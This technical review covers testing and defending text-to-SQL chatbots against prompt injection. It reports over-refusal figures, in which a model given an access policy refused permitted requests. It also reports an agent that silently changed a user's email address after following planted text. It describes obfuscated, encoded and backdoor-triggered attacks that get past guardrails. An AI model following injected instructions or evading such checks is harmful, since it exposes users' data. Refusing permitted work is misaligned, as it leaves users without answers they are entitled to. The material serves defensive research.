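In May 2026, Motlagh and colleagues published a test of three guardrails around a text-to-SQL chatbot. The results include separate scores for obfuscated requests, one of the five kinds of attack in the test.

The first two guardrails check the user's prompt. One is a keyword filter, and the other is a classifier, Phi-3-mini. The researchers trained the classifier on 1,700 records, drawn at random from a collection of SQL injection commands and one of conversations between airline agents and customers. GPT-4o then writes the query, and the third guardrail, another keyword filter, checks the SQL. It permits only certain characters and rejects any query that contains a forbidden word. The list of forbidden words follows the categories of sqlmap, a tool that automates classic SQL injection.

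The chatbot connected to the database as the root user, which has unlimited rights, so a harmful query that got past all three guardrails could do anything.

### Recall, false alarms and F1

A guardrail can miss an attack or flag a harmless request. Recall is the share of attacks that it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless requests that it flags. Precision is the share of its alerts that are real attacks. Let *TP* be the number of attacks flagged, *FN* the number of attacks missed and *FP* the number of harmless requests flagged. The F1 score combines precision and recall:

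$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} \qquad F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

F1 reaches 100% only if the guardrail flags every attack and nothing else. Motlagh and colleagues report these F1 scores for each guardrail on its own:

| Kind of attack | Filter on the prompt | Classifier | Filter on the SQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct SQL injection | 6.90% | 96.30% | 88.00% |
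| Unfinished text for the model to complete | 0% | 96.97% | 98.00% |
| Obfuscated request | 0% | 91.89% | 91.89% |
| Order to ignore the rules | 55.00% | 98.48% | 97.96% |
| Combination of attacks | 9.08% | 81.25% | 94.44% |

The prompt filter caught no obfuscated requests at all, as one would expect from a filter that compares words while the attacker chooses them. The researchers then combined the guardrails, with these results for obfuscated requests:

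| Guardrails in use | Recall | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt filter and classifier | 85% | 4.86% |
| Prompt filter and SQL filter | 85% | 2.16% |
| Classifier and SQL filter | 95% | 2.70% |
| All three | 95% | 4.86% |

Adding the prompt filter to the other two caught no more attacks of any kind, but it nearly doubled the false alarms.

### How much can 20 prompts show?

The recall of 95% probably comes from only 20 obfuscated prompts. A guardrail that catches 17 of 20 attacks and raises no false alarms has an F1 score of 91.89% (34/37), and catching 19 of 20 gives a recall of 95%. If so, the classifier and the SQL filter both caught 15 of the prompts, each caught two that the other missed, and one prompt got past both.

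With so few prompts, the true recall could be much lower. If the guardrails caught each obfuscated request with probability *p*, the chance of catching at least 19 out of 20 would be:

$$\Pr[X \ge 19] = 20\,p^{19}(1-p) + p^{20}$$

A guardrail that detects 75% of disguised requests would catch at least 19 out of 20 in a test about 2.4% of the time. The usual 95% confidence interval for a result of 19 out of 20 runs from about 75% to 99.9%. The interval applies only if future attacks resemble those in the test, but real attackers can study the chatbot's replies and adapt. Even without adapting, an attacker whose disguises each had an independent 5% chance of getting through would have a better than even chance of at least one success in 14 attempts.

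The SQL filter seems to have raised no false alarms, although it forbids words that ordinary analysis needs, such as `JOIN` and `GROUP`. The test is therefore unlikely to have included ordinary prompts that use those words. A company could allow them, but some of the filter's 17 catches may have depended on blocking them, so the published recall would no longer apply.

The classifier's task may also have been easy, because its harmless training examples were all conversations about flights and its malicious ones were SQL commands. It could have learned to separate them by topic or by the presence of SQL, and neither would help it much in judging an accountant's unusual but legitimate question. Motlagh and colleagues themselves call solid resistance to obfuscation an open question.

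### Why most alerts would be false

F1 and precision depend on how common attacks are. When Motlagh and colleagues increased the number of ordinary prompts in their test from 20 to 180, F1 on obfuscated requests fell from 97.44% to 86.36% with the classifier and the SQL filter in use. The scores are consistent with 19 detected attacks throughout and a rise in false alarms from zero to five, so F1 fell without the guardrails becoming any worse at detecting attacks.

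In a company's chatbot, attacks are probably much rarer than in any of these tests. Suppose that 10 out of 10,000 requests are attacks and that all three guardrails are in use:

| | Flagged | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 attacks | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| 9,990 harmless requests | 486 | 9,504 |

Only about one alert in 52 would be a real attack. In general, if a share π of requests are attacks, *r* is the recall and *f* is the false-alarm rate, then:

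$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

Without the prompt filter, there would be about 270 false alarms instead of 486, and one alert in 29 would be real. For half of the alerts to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be below 0.1%. The published rates are consistent with a test of about 185 harmless prompts, which is too few to confirm such a low rate. A guardrail with no false alarms in 185 prompts could still have a false-alarm rate of up to about 1.6%. Confirming a rate below 0.1% would take roughly 3,000 harmless prompts with no false alarms.

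The harm from false alarms depends on what happens after an alert. If the chatbot refuses the request, 486 people have to rephrase a legitimate question or do without an answer. A company might accept that to protect sensitive data. If a security analyst has to read every alert, they can easily overlook the nine or ten real attacks.

### Near-perfect scores on familiar attacks

Chafik, Ezzini and Berrada (2025), in *Enhancing security in text-to-SQL systems*, published by Cambridge University Press, report much higher scores. They built a dataset called SQLShield, which contains about 5,400 malicious and 5,100 safe pairs of a question and its query. The safe pairs come from two public text-to-SQL datasets. The malicious ones fall into four groups:

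| Malicious question | Pairs |
|---|---|
| An ordinary question with an injection pattern in place of a value | 3,000 |
| A finished SQL statement in place of a question | 1,000 |
| A plain request for a harmful action or sensitive information, including paraphrases | 1,000 |
| An order to disregard the prompt's rules | 400 |

Chafik and colleagues trained one classifier on the questions and another on the queries. On test examples from the same dataset, the question classifier had an F1 score of 99.7% and the query classifier had one of 99.8%. However, a program generated the largest group of examples by inserting one of ten injection patterns into existing questions, so the test examples contained much the same patterns as the training examples. The dataset also has no category for encoded requests. The scores are therefore little evidence of how well the classifiers detect disguises beyond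 simple paraphrases.

The researchers then built both classifiers into an agent framework. GPT-3.5 Turbo coordinates the steps by writing short programs that check the question, generate the query and check the query before it runs. Without the framework, GPT-3.5 wrote malicious queries for 139 of 200 malicious questions, and GPT-4 wrote them for 117. With the framework, none of the 200 questions reached the text-to-SQL model. These questions also came from SQLShield, so the result has the same weakness as the F1 scores.

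Their backdoor test is more informative about disguise. They planted a backdoor in a small text-to-SQL model, triggered by a word added to ordinary questions. The question classifier flagged only 16 of 300 questions containing the trigger. The query classifier flagged all 300 of the resulting queries, which were either harmful or invalid. This supports putting the main check on the query.

The complete framework rejected only 290 of the 300 questions, although the query classifier alone would have stopped them all. The paper doesn't explain the difference. GPT-3.5 may sometimes have failed to call a classifier or misused the result. A developer could avoid this risk by having ordinary code run both checks every time. Each check took only about 11 milliseconds, compared with 3.46 seconds for the whole system to produce a query.

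The query classifier receives no information about the user, so more training examples would not help it detect valid queries for rows the user isn't entitled to see.

### Do scores carry over to other data?

A detector can score well on one benchmark and fail on another. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) tested fifteen prompt-injection detectors on data that agents receive from tools, such as emails, bank transactions and customer records. The detectors look for planted instructions, as the Lisbon group's second model does when it reads query results. Liu set each detector's threshold, the score above which it flags a text, so that the detector flagged 1% of harmless texts.

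At that setting, a detector called PIGuard caught 95.1% of attacks in BIPIA, a benchmark of injected emails, tables and code questions. It caught only 2.1% in AgentDojo, which simulates an agent's work with tools such as a calendar and a bank account. Liu found 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs in PIGuard's training data. The detectors' rankings on BIPIA were almost unrelated to their rankings on AgentDojo.

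False alarms also varied widely between detectors. At their default thresholds, some detectors flagged no harmless tool outputs, while one flagged 93.1% of the records in τ-bench, a simulation of customer service at a shop and an airline. PIGuard gave its highest possible score to a harmless message confirming a password change. A detector that raises few false alarms on prose can raise many on database records. ProtectAI v2, for example, flagged 0.5% of ordinary web pages but 66.9% of the τ-bench records.

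Agents often read several outputs during a task, so false alarms add up. ProtectAI v2 flagged 30.1% of harmless outputs in AgentDojo, but 69.1% of the tasks contained at least one flagged output. An application that stopped at each alert would fail to complete most ordinary tasks.

Horizon-Labs, which was trained on the kind of data that agents read, was the best detector on both agent benchmarks. It caught 82.2% of attacks in AgentDojo and all of them in τ-bench, with almost no false alarms, but it caught only 37.7% in BIPIA. A developer therefore needs to test a detector on results from the application's own database. Liu used fixed attacks from public benchmarks and notes that an attacker who targeted a particular detector would lower its detection rate.

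### Newer tests on encoded input

Several tests from 2025 and 2026 use encoded requests for harmful content in general, not for SQL. They show whether a guardrail can recognise a disguised request, but not whether a text-to-SQL model would turn it into a harmful query.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unread or Unenforced?*, gave 100 harmful prompts in 19 encodings to two open guard models, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard. Neither model blocked more than two of the 100 prompts in any true cipher. They blocked many more with some superficial changes, such as lookalike letters or invisible characters. Llama Guard 3 blocked 85 of the prompts written in full-width letters, a wide form of the alphabet used in East Asian text, but WildGuard blocked none. Standard Unicode normalisation converts these letters to ordinary ones, so a few lines of code run before the guard would remove this disguise.

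The researchers also examined the guards' internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text, to find out whether a guard had failed to decode a request or had decoded it and allowed it anyway. When the 100 harmful prompts had invisible characters between their letters, Llama Guard 3 allowed about 8 of them and WildGuard about 7 even though the guards' activations showed signs of the harmful content. Better safety training might fix these failures, but better decoding would not. For the ciphers, the method could not distinguish between the two explanations.

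WildGuard also blocked 45 of 100 harmless plain-text prompts on the same topics as the harmful ones. When the harmful prompts had extra marks attached to their letters, it blocked only 25. It was therefore more likely to block a harmless plain prompt than a disguised attack, so the 25 blocked prompts alone don't show that it protects against this disguise.

Decoding the text before classifying it helps with known encodings. *DecipherGuard* reports that Llama Guard stopped 81.64% of unsafe prompts in their original form but 57.48% after attackers rewrote them. The paper's own guard, which decodes first, stopped 94.05% of the rewritten prompts. In *Reflex-Guard* (2026), a detector that decodes Base64 before classifying the prompt flagged all 100 harmful prompts in that encoding.

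The same detector missed all 60 prompts from an attack that restructures the request instead of encoding it. With its threshold lowered from 0.25 to 0.03, the detector caught all 60 and still raised no false alarms on 2,000 harmless prompts. However, a company would have to choose the threshold before knowing which disguise an attacker will use.

More varied training data can also help. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) reports that adding just 24 examples of obfuscated and split-up attacks raised a detector's score on one test subset from 66.7% to 96.5%. Using a larger model or more training data did not produce a comparable gain. This suggests that the detector struggled mainly because it had seen too few examples of these disguises, so it could also miss new kinds.

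A guard that becomes better at catching disguised attacks may also flag more harmless text that looks unusual. Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026), in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, compared fifteen guards on Russian requests, both plain and disguised. The disguises included random capitals, inserted symbols and Russian written in Latin letters, and the researchers applied them to harmless requests as well as harmful ones. The table shows the results for four of the guards:

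| Guard | False alarms, plain | Missed attacks, plain | False alarms, disguised | Missed attacks, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro | 2% | 5% | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 3% | 8% | 5% | 15% |
| YuFeng-XGuard-Reason-8B | 3% | 10% | 3% | 21% |
| Llama-Guard-4-12B | 7% | 38% | 24% | 16% |

Llama-Guard-4-12B missed fewer attacks when they were disguised, but it also flagged about a quarter of the harmless disguised requests. It may have been reacting partly to the unusual spelling. The researchers built HiveTraceGuard-Pro themselves and used this test set while developing it, so its results may be too favourable. Even so, it flagged 26.2% of harmless requests typed with the wrong keyboard layout, a common accident for people who switch between Russian and English.

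### Learned detectors and fixed rules

Learned detectors can do worse than fixed rules, even at detecting SQL attacks. In *Adversarial SQL Injection Generation with LLM-Based Architectures*, Karakoc and Yilmaz (2026) found that machine-generated attack strings generally got past learned web application firewalls far more often than rule-based ones. They tested classic SQL injection, not text-to-SQL systems.

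Some learned detectors still catch most attacks in familiar encodings. *Enhancing Web Application Firewalls with Machine Learning for SQL Injection Detection* (2026) tested one on 2,291 malicious queries, also from classic SQL injection. Recall was 99.74% on the original queries and 99.17% after URL encoding, which web addresses use for special characters. Inserting comments into the queries lowered recall to 96.38%, raising the number of missed attacks from about 6 on the original queries to about 83. The detector had to learn to ignore the comments, whereas a SQL parser drops them when it builds the syntax tree.

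## How does testing differ from classic SQL injection testing?

In classic SQL injection testing, the tester looks for input that the database reads as SQL. *Assessing the Impact of Firewalls and Database Proxies on SQL Injection Testing* (Appelt, Alshahwan and Briand, 2014) defines a vulnerability as an input that a system treats at least partly as SQL code in at least one execution. This definition still suits a value design, where a programmer wrote the query and the model only supplies values, but not a statement design, where the model writes the query. A question in plain English never reaches the database, so no part of it can become SQL code, even if the model responds by deleting a table. The tester instead has to find out whether users can make the application run queries that exceed their rights.

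### How a scanner finds the classic flaw

A tester logs in as wiley on the site where people list their belongings, searches for "lamp" and notes the result. The tester then repeats the search twice, adding a SQL condition that is always true the first time and always false the second. If the site handles input correctly, the database treats the added SQL as part of the item's name and finds nothing either time. If the site is vulnerable, the true condition returns the lamp and the false one returns nothing. Only the condition changed between these two searches, so the database must have evaluated it.

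*Practical Identification of SQL Injection Vulnerabilities* (Dougherty, 2012), a guide for the US government's computer emergency team, describes two other techniques. In one, the tester sends broken SQL and looks for a database error message. In the other, the tester sends a command that makes the database pause, then times the response. *Testing for SQL Injection* (Y-Security, 2026), a copy of OWASP's web testing guide, adds a fourth technique, in which the tester makes the database contact an outside server.

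The open-source tool sqlmap automates these comparisons. In Dougherty's demonstrations, it identified a flaw in a WordPress plugin after 30 requests and one in a login form after 39. Before injecting anything, sqlmap checks that identical requests return nearly the same page. A stable page makes it easier to spot differences caused by an injection, as 0xh4shdumb explains in *SQLMap Output Description*.

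The pages don't have to match exactly. In a talk on automating such tests, Hotchkies (2004) pointed out that web pages usually contain other changing content, so a character-by-character comparison fails. The tool sqlmap tries to filter out this content. But the method relies on the application building the same query from the same input every time.

### What changes when a model writes the query

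If wiley asks a chatbot what anna has listed, his question contains no SQL and no condition that a tester could switch from true to false. A scanner that sends only injection strings never sends this question, so it can't find the fault.

If the tester does send SQL, the model may rewrite it differently each time. This probably explains why sqlmap couldn't extract any data from the service that Mohamed tested, because reading data through true-or-false answers takes many correct answers. A tool that halves the possibilities with each question needs seven answers to identify one of 128 characters, so a ten-letter table name takes 70. If each answer is right 90% of the time, the chance that all 70 are right is about one in 1,600:

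$$0.9^{70} \approx 0.0006$$

A tool could send each question several times and take the majority answer, but this multiplies the number of requests. It also fails if the model usually rewrites a question wrongly.

Selvi (2024), writing for the security company NCC Group in *Non-Deterministic Nature of Prompt Injection*, considers randomness the big difference from SQL injection. Databases are deterministic, but most language models, as developers configure them, can respond differently to the same input. He demonstrated this with an injected instruction meant to make an application always answer "Secure". The application first answered "Insecure", which might have led a tester used to SQL injection to conclude that it was well protected. The attack worked when Selvi sent the same input again.

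A tester can also miss an attack that worked. After hours of apparent failure, the Synack tester testing a chatbot that filtered requests by intent noticed that the server was returning all its earlier responses together. Some of his earlier prompts had worked, but they failed when he sent them again.

Replies can be wrong as well as inconsistent. Selvi warns that a model may invent a list of its instructions, or elaborate on something nonexistent that the attacker mentioned. A database chatbot could similarly say it has deleted a table when no query ran, or make up a plausible email address for anna. An attack can also succeed without showing in the reply, as when the Lisbon group's agent changed a user's email address and replied normally.

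Each of the classic signals therefore has an innocent explanation that a tester has to rule out:

| Classic signal | What else can cause it when a model writes the query |
|---|---|
| Database error | The model wrote faulty SQL in response to a harmless question. |
| Different answers to a true and a false condition | The model turned the two requests into unrelated queries. |
| Delay | The model wrote a longer answer, or an agent sent more queries. |
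| Connection to the tester's server | An agent used a web tool, and the database did nothing. |

The signals can also be missing when an attack works. An agent that receives a database error may correct its query and try again, so the tester never sees the error.

### Why the database log is the best test oracle

A test oracle is what a tester observes to decide whether an attack succeeded. Someone testing a website from outside can usually observe only the application's output. Appelt and colleagues compared this with observing the database. They ran two tools on a hotel booking service and SugarCRM, a customer management system. The first, sqlmap, relies on the application's output. The second, their own prototype, used a database proxy, a program between the application and the database that monitors every finished SQL statement.

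The prototype and sqlmap each found six flaws in the hotel service, but the prototype needed an average of 6.3 tries per flaw and sqlmap about 1,307. In SugarCRM, the prototype found six flaws with an average of two tries, while sqlmap found an average of 3.87 flaws with about 567 tries. Even classic testing with sqlmap gave varying results, so the researchers ran it 30 times on each application.

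The oracle probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because the two tools also generated their attacks differently. The proxy also accepted weaker evidence. The prototype's successful inputs changed the structure of a statement but produced invalid SQL, so an attacker would have gained nothing from those exact inputs. Appelt and colleagues suggest also checking that the statement can run.

The proxy had learned the normal forms of each application's statements and flagged anything new. In a text-to-SQL system, this rule would flag a large share of ordinary questions. A tester can still use the record of executed statements, but has to compare each statement with the rights of the user who asked the question. The comparison can turn out in several ways:

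| Chatbot's reply | Database log | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Reports that it deleted a table | No deletion | The reply is false, and the attack failed. |
| Answers the question normally | An update to another user's record | The attack succeeded and the reply hid it. |
| Refuses to show private data | A query that read the private data | The database released data that the user had no right to. |
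| Gives a false answer | Only a correct query | Planted text may have changed the answer. |

In the third case, a tester who read only the reply would report the system as safe. *AI security testing*, a current guide from the OWASP AI Exchange, sets a stricter standard for systems that retrieve documents. Such a system fails if its search component returns text the user isn't allowed to see, even if the model doesn't use it. The same reasoning applies to database rows, because a differently worded request might get the model to repeat them.

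The log is not enough in the fourth case. The query is correct, so the tester has to compare the reply with the rows that the database returned. If all users share one database account, the log also doesn't show who was asking, so the tester has to link each statement to a conversation. A statement may also appear in the log even though the database rejected it or later undid its changes. Comparing the data before and after the test shows whether the changes were kept.

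A log also helps a tester name the flaw correctly. The Synack tester who got a chatbot to describe a table had no log, but the chatbot presented its reply as the result of an SQL query. He classified the flaw as prompt injection and excessive agency, meaning that the agent had more access to the database than its user should have had. The label affects the repair because a developer who reads "SQL injection" may look for a place where the program joins a value into a query, and there may be none here.

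### Carrying out an authorised test

These tests can delete data or stop a server. Dougherty therefore insists on explicit permission from the people responsible for the system and on a test environment that accurately simulates production. OWASP AI Exchange advises using the same model version, prompts, tools and permissions as in production. A copy of the system with invented customers meets all these conditions.

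The tester starts by finding out whether the model writes whole queries or only supplies values, and whether it can send a second query after reading the results of the first. Outsiders' text may enter through the chat, web forms, uploaded files or column comments, and each route needs its own tests. The tester also lists what the chatbot's database account can do and what each kind of user is supposed to see. Without the second list, the tester can't tell whether a query broke the rules.

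Next, the tester plants marker records, which are invented rows with values that occur nowhere else. Anna might get an item whose name is a random string of 12 letters. If that string turns up when wiley is logged in, the model can't have generated it by chance, since there are about 95 quadrillion such strings. By contrast, one example in OWASP AI Exchange's guide pairs a request for someone's phone number with a detector that looks for any series of digits, which an invented number would also set off.

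Different markers test different boundaries, such as another user's row, a forbidden column or a table that the chatbot should never touch. A marker that wiley is allowed to see is a useful control, because if the chatbot can't find it, the test isn't working. The tester should search the returned rows as well as the reply, because the model might encode a marker in its reply. Markers don't reveal leaks through totals, such as when an employee could work out a protected tax payment from two permitted sums. For these, the tester has to calculate whether the permitted answers together reveal the protected value.

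The tester then sets up logging for the user's request, the full prompt, the SQL the model wrote, the SQL the database executed, the returned rows and the reply. The two versions of the SQL can differ because a guardrail may block or rewrite the query before it runs. Pedro and colleagues kept a similar record of prompts, outputs and intermediate steps when they tested existing applications. OWASP AI Exchange's *Input threats* also recommends logging the model version.

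With the logs in place, the tester checks each layer alone. To test the database's permissions, they connect with the chatbot's account and run a forbidden statement. To test the check on generated SQL, they submit forbidden and permitted queries to it without involving the model. OWASP AI Exchange recommends such direct tests of the controls on an agent's tools. If the tester only attacked through the model and it happened to refuse every attack, the controls behind it would go untested.

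NVISO's *Why the pentesting playbook doesn’t fit* (2026) argues that test methods built for deterministic software fail when testers apply them to AI. This is true of the model, but a text-to-SQL system also contains deterministic software, such as the database. Its permission checks return the same result for the same account every time, so one attempt per permission is enough.

Testing the layers separately also finds weaknesses that a test of the whole system would probably miss. For example, if the model writes a forbidden query in 10% of attempts, and the check on the SQL independently misses 5% of forbidden queries, an attack gets past both in 0.5% of attempts. Twenty trials of the whole system would then have about a 10% chance of showing at least one success. If the tester instead sends 20 different forbidden queries straight to the check, the chance of finding a gap is 64%.

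Testers still need to test the complete system through the interface that real users have, because its layers affect one another. Appelt and colleagues ran their tools with and without a web application firewall, a filter on incoming requests. With the firewall on, the prototype found only three of the six flaws in SugarCRM. For the other three, the firewall was blocking valid requests as well as attacks, because it rejected any request with more than five special characters. Testing with ordinary questions would reveal whether a guardrail seems effective only because it blocks normal use.

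The tester then varies the attacks' wording, language, encoding and entry route. Some attacks should stretch over several messages, since OWASP AI Exchange warns that a system that resists a single request may still fail later in a conversation. Human testers who can adapt are valuable. CAISI, the American government's centre for AI standards, reports on a competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models, and at least one attempt succeeded against each model.

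### How many repetitions are enough?

If an attack succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* trials is:

$$\Pr[\text{at least one success}] = 1-(1-p)^n$$

An attack that works 10% of the time will therefore show up in 20 trials with a probability of 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Rarer attacks need far more trials:

| True success rate | Seen at least once in 20 trials | Seen at least once in 100 trials |
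|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 64% | 99.4% |
| 1% | 18% | 63% |

The tester usually has the opposite problem of seeing no successes and wanting to know how common the attack could still be. The upper 95% bound is the success rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/n}$$

For 20 trials, this gives a bound of about 14%. An attack that works one time in eight could still produce no successes in 20 trials. To bring the bound below 1%, the tester needs 299 trials without a success. Even a 1% chance adds up over repeated attempts, so the tester should compare the bound with any limit on how often a user can try.

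The same arithmetic applies to testing a fix. If an attack worked in 10% of trials and the developer's fix did nothing, a retest of 20 trials would still show no successes about one time in eight. Developers who change a prompt and try the old attack only a few times can easily believe they have solved the problem when they haven't.

The trials also have to be independent, so each should start a new conversation. Repeating a trial at a temperature of zero adds little information, as in the Lisbon group's 20 runs of each attack.

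Repeating one wording shows only how reliably that wording works. Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations* reports that the average success rate rose from 57% to 80% when American government researchers repeated attacks on agents. If every attack had had the same independent 57% chance, three attempts would have raised the rate to 92%. The smaller rise suggests that some attacks nearly always worked and others hardly ever did. With 200 trials, testers would therefore usually learn more from trying 20 wordings ten times each than from trying one wording 200 times.

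OWASP AI Exchange tells testers to report how often an attack succeeded, not just whether the system passed. It adds that they shouldn't dismiss a result with serious consequences because it is rare. If a customer's question deletes a table once in 300 trials, the system has failed, and the rate mainly helps the developer judge whether a later fix made a difference.

A result also applies only to the version tested. A new model may write different queries from the same prompt, and a new schema or changed permissions may expose different data. After any of these changes, the tester should rerun the attacks that worked before, along with the ordinary questions. OWASP AI Exchange recommends rerunning tests regularly, at least before each deployment, and updating the selection of attacks as new ones become known.

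### What automated tools can find

sqlmap remains useful for value designs, especially if the tester can replace the model with a program that returns chosen values. The randomness then disappears, and the tool can examine the code that builds the query. OWASP AI Exchange also advises combining tests of the AI with conventional ones, because the software around an agent can have ordinary SQL injection flaws of its own.

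General test tools for language models include NVIDIA's garak, Microsoft's PyRIT and the open-source Promptfoo. The OWASP AI Exchange reviewed them in September 2024, rating their popularity, support, scalability and ease of integration, but not how many flaws they find. Its table of threats lists none of them as testing for injection in a model's output.

Promptfoo's *SQL Injection Plugin* now provides such a test. It generates requests that hide SQL commands in ordinary business questions, then assesses the system's response, partly by whether the system refuses to run the injected SQL or appears to run it. For the reasons above, a response that suggests the SQL ran is weak evidence that it did, so a tester should compare the plugin's verdicts with the database log. The published examples all contain pieces of SQL, as classic attacks do, and would not reveal that the chatbot shows anna's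 belongings to wiley when he simply asks.

To test the model on its own, a tester could adapt Promptfoo's *Evaluating LLM text-to-SQL performance*, a guide to checking the quality of generated SQL. Promptfoo puts different values into a question template and collects the resulting queries. This set-up is meant for improving prompts, but it could also show how often a model writes a query that a given user shouldn't be able to run. OWASP's *AI Testing Guide*, a broader standard, has separate tests for direct and indirect prompt injection, and a text-to-SQL system needs both.

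All these tests work better if the attacks fit the application. Pedro and colleagues tried to automate this with a model that writes its own attacks. They started from the analysts' 361 prompts against their job site. They kept failed prompts that closely resembled successful ones, and had a language model reword the prompts to enlarge the collection. They then trained Mistral-7B, a small open model, on the result and let it make up to 40 attempts at each attack on the five open-source applications. It succeeded in these cases:

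| Attack | Applications using GPT-3.5 | Applications using GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct request that changes data | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Planted false answer | 3 of 4 | 0 of 5 |
| Planted instruction that changes data | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Total | 9 of 11 | 2 of 12 |

The tool found 11 of the 23 possible attacks, or 48%, while the human analysts found 22. With GPT-4, the analysts succeeded in all 12 cases, and a developer who relied on the tool would have missed ten of them. Pedro and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of the task and the small amount of training data. The training prompts also came from attacks on a site that used GPT-3.5, so the tool may have learned a style that suited that model. A tool built on a late-2026 model could probably write better attacks, but its failures would still need to be interpreted with the same caution. A developer can save any prompt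 that works and run it again whenever the model changes.

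## Which defences work whatever form the input takes?

A plain order, a paraphrase and an encoded message can all lead a model to write the same query. A defence that depends only on the query and the logged-in user therefore treats them alike. If *D*(*q*, *u*) is its decision about a query *q* from a user *u*, then for any two requests *x* and *x′*:

$$m(x) = m(x') \implies D(m(x), u) = D(m(x'), u)$$

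An input filter is not guaranteed to work for every form of input, because its decision depends on the input itself. The other defences differ in how much text they have to interpret. Database permissions don't require interpreting the request, and a check on generated SQL only has to parse one query correctly. A model that looks for planted instructions has to understand them in whatever language or encoding they are written.

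### Letting the model choose among prewritten queries

In the most restrictive design, programmers write every query in advance, and the model only picks one and fills in values. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, call this the action-selector pattern. The site where people list their belongings could give its chatbot two queries:

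```sql
SELECT itemname FROM items WHERE owner = $1;
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM items WHERE owner = $1 AND itemname = $2;
```

The application takes the owner (`$1`) from the login, and the model supplies only the item's name (`$2`). Neither query can delete the table, whether wiley asks the chatbot to do so in English, Zulu or Base64. If he asks what anna has listed, he will see at most his own items.

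The pattern also keeps query results away from the model. The program displays the rows itself, so an instruction planted in the data can't trigger another query or change the chatbot's answer. A visitor may still see the planted text, but only as part of a row.

A model that can only choose from prewritten queries can still pick the wrong one, and a prewritten query can be unsafe, for example if it looks up any order number without checking who placed the order. But a programmer can review a short list of queries before launch, which nobody can do for all the SQL that a model might write. Pedro and colleagues put this design first in their advice to developers. Its drawback is that the chatbot can't answer a question that no programmer foresaw.

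### Restricting the database account

If the model does write its own SQL, the rights of the database account set the outer limit on what the SQL can do. This command gives an account called `chatbot` the right to read two columns of one table:

```sql
GRANT SELECT (owner, itemname) ON items TO chatbot;
```

If the account has no other rights, the database rejects any attempt to delete the table or read a password. Writing files requires a separate right, so such an account would also have prevented the worst outcome of the flaw in Neuron, where a query that looked like a read could write a file. Pedro and colleagues add that developers should move sensitive information into tables or databases that the model's account can't reach.

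A read-only database account needs no maintenance and would fail only through a bug in the database, according to *Safely executing LLM-generated SQL*, a guide from the makers of HeimdaLLM, a tool that checks generated queries. *An Iterative LangGraph Agent for Text-to-SQL* (Rao, Swarnakar and Syed, 2026) describes an assistant that uses such an account to answer questions about 8.6 million crime reports from Chicago. The account couldn't block any legitimate question, since all of them only required reading. By contrast, a rule-based filter meant to keep out irrelevant questions rejected the same eight of 96 legitimate ones in every run.

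Tighter permissions can leave users without an answer. When the sales analyst from the earlier example asks about revenue per employee, the model may write a query that uses forbidden columns, and the analyst gets an error. Fei and colleagues point out that the analyst can't tell from the error whether a permitted query could have answered the question.

A developer can reduce such errors by also putting the access policy in the prompt. If the database enforces the policy, the model's mistakes inconvenience users but don't compromise data. However, a model given the policy in its prompt may refuse requests that the policy permits. In Fei and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this in 1.8% of all cases on BIRD and 8.6% on LiveSQLBench.

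Permission errors can also help detect attacks. David C expects attackers to need several attempts, and advises companies to watch for failed tool calls. One error means little, because models also trigger them when answering ordinary questions, but twenty in one conversation are worth investigating.

### Why read-only access stops neither leaks nor false answers

A read-only account prevents changes to the data but not leaks. If the account can read the whole `items` table, wiley can still get a list of anna's belongings, and limits on columns don't separate his rows from hers.

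A read-only account also fails to stop planted false answers, because the chatbot does not need to write anything to the database. On the Lisbon group's job site, the attacker submits a vacancy containing a hidden instruction, and the site saves it through an account that needs permission to add postings. The chatbot's account only reads the vacancy, which the visitor is entitled to see. The harm occurs when the model then follows the hidden instruction.

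### Rules for individual rows

Row-level security, a feature of some databases, separates wiley's rows from anna's. In PostgreSQL, a developer can turn it on for the `items` table and add a rule:

```sql
ALTER TABLE items ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
CREATE POLICY own_items ON items USING (owner = current_user);
```

Here `current_user` is the database account that the session is using. Suppose that wiley's session uses an account called `wiley` and the model writes the query for anna's belongings. The database applies the rule as well as the query's own condition, so a row would have to meet both:

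```sql
owner = 'anna' AND owner = 'wiley'
```

No row does, so wiley gets an empty list. Claiming to be anna in the chat doesn't change the account on the connection.

Few public websites create a database account for every visitor. Many use one shared account and store the visitor's name in a session setting, which the row-level rule reads. This is safe only if the generated SQL can't change the setting. PostgreSQL also exempts superusers and normally the table's owner from row-level rules, so the rules may not restrict a connection that has more privileges than it needs.

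The rules take work to write and maintain. HeimdaLLM warns that databases differ in whether and how they support such rules, that rules spanning many tables become complicated, and that schema changes require new ones. The database also leaves out forbidden rows without warning. If wiley asks how many cameras people have listed, the database counts only his, and the chatbot may present the result as the total for the whole site. The developer should tell the model which rows it can see so it can word the answer correctly.

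Another option in HeimdaLLM's guide is to give each user a separate database with a copy of only their data. The user can then run any query on it, and even a deletion affects only the copy. But the company has to build and host the copies, and update them whenever the data changes.

### Checking the syntax tree

A program between the model and the database can parse each query and compare its syntax tree with an allow-list of statement types, tables, columns and functions. Suppose that wiley asks whether he has listed his drop-leaf table, and the model writes this:

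```sql
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM items
WHERE owner = 'wiley' AND itemname = 'drop-leaf table';
```

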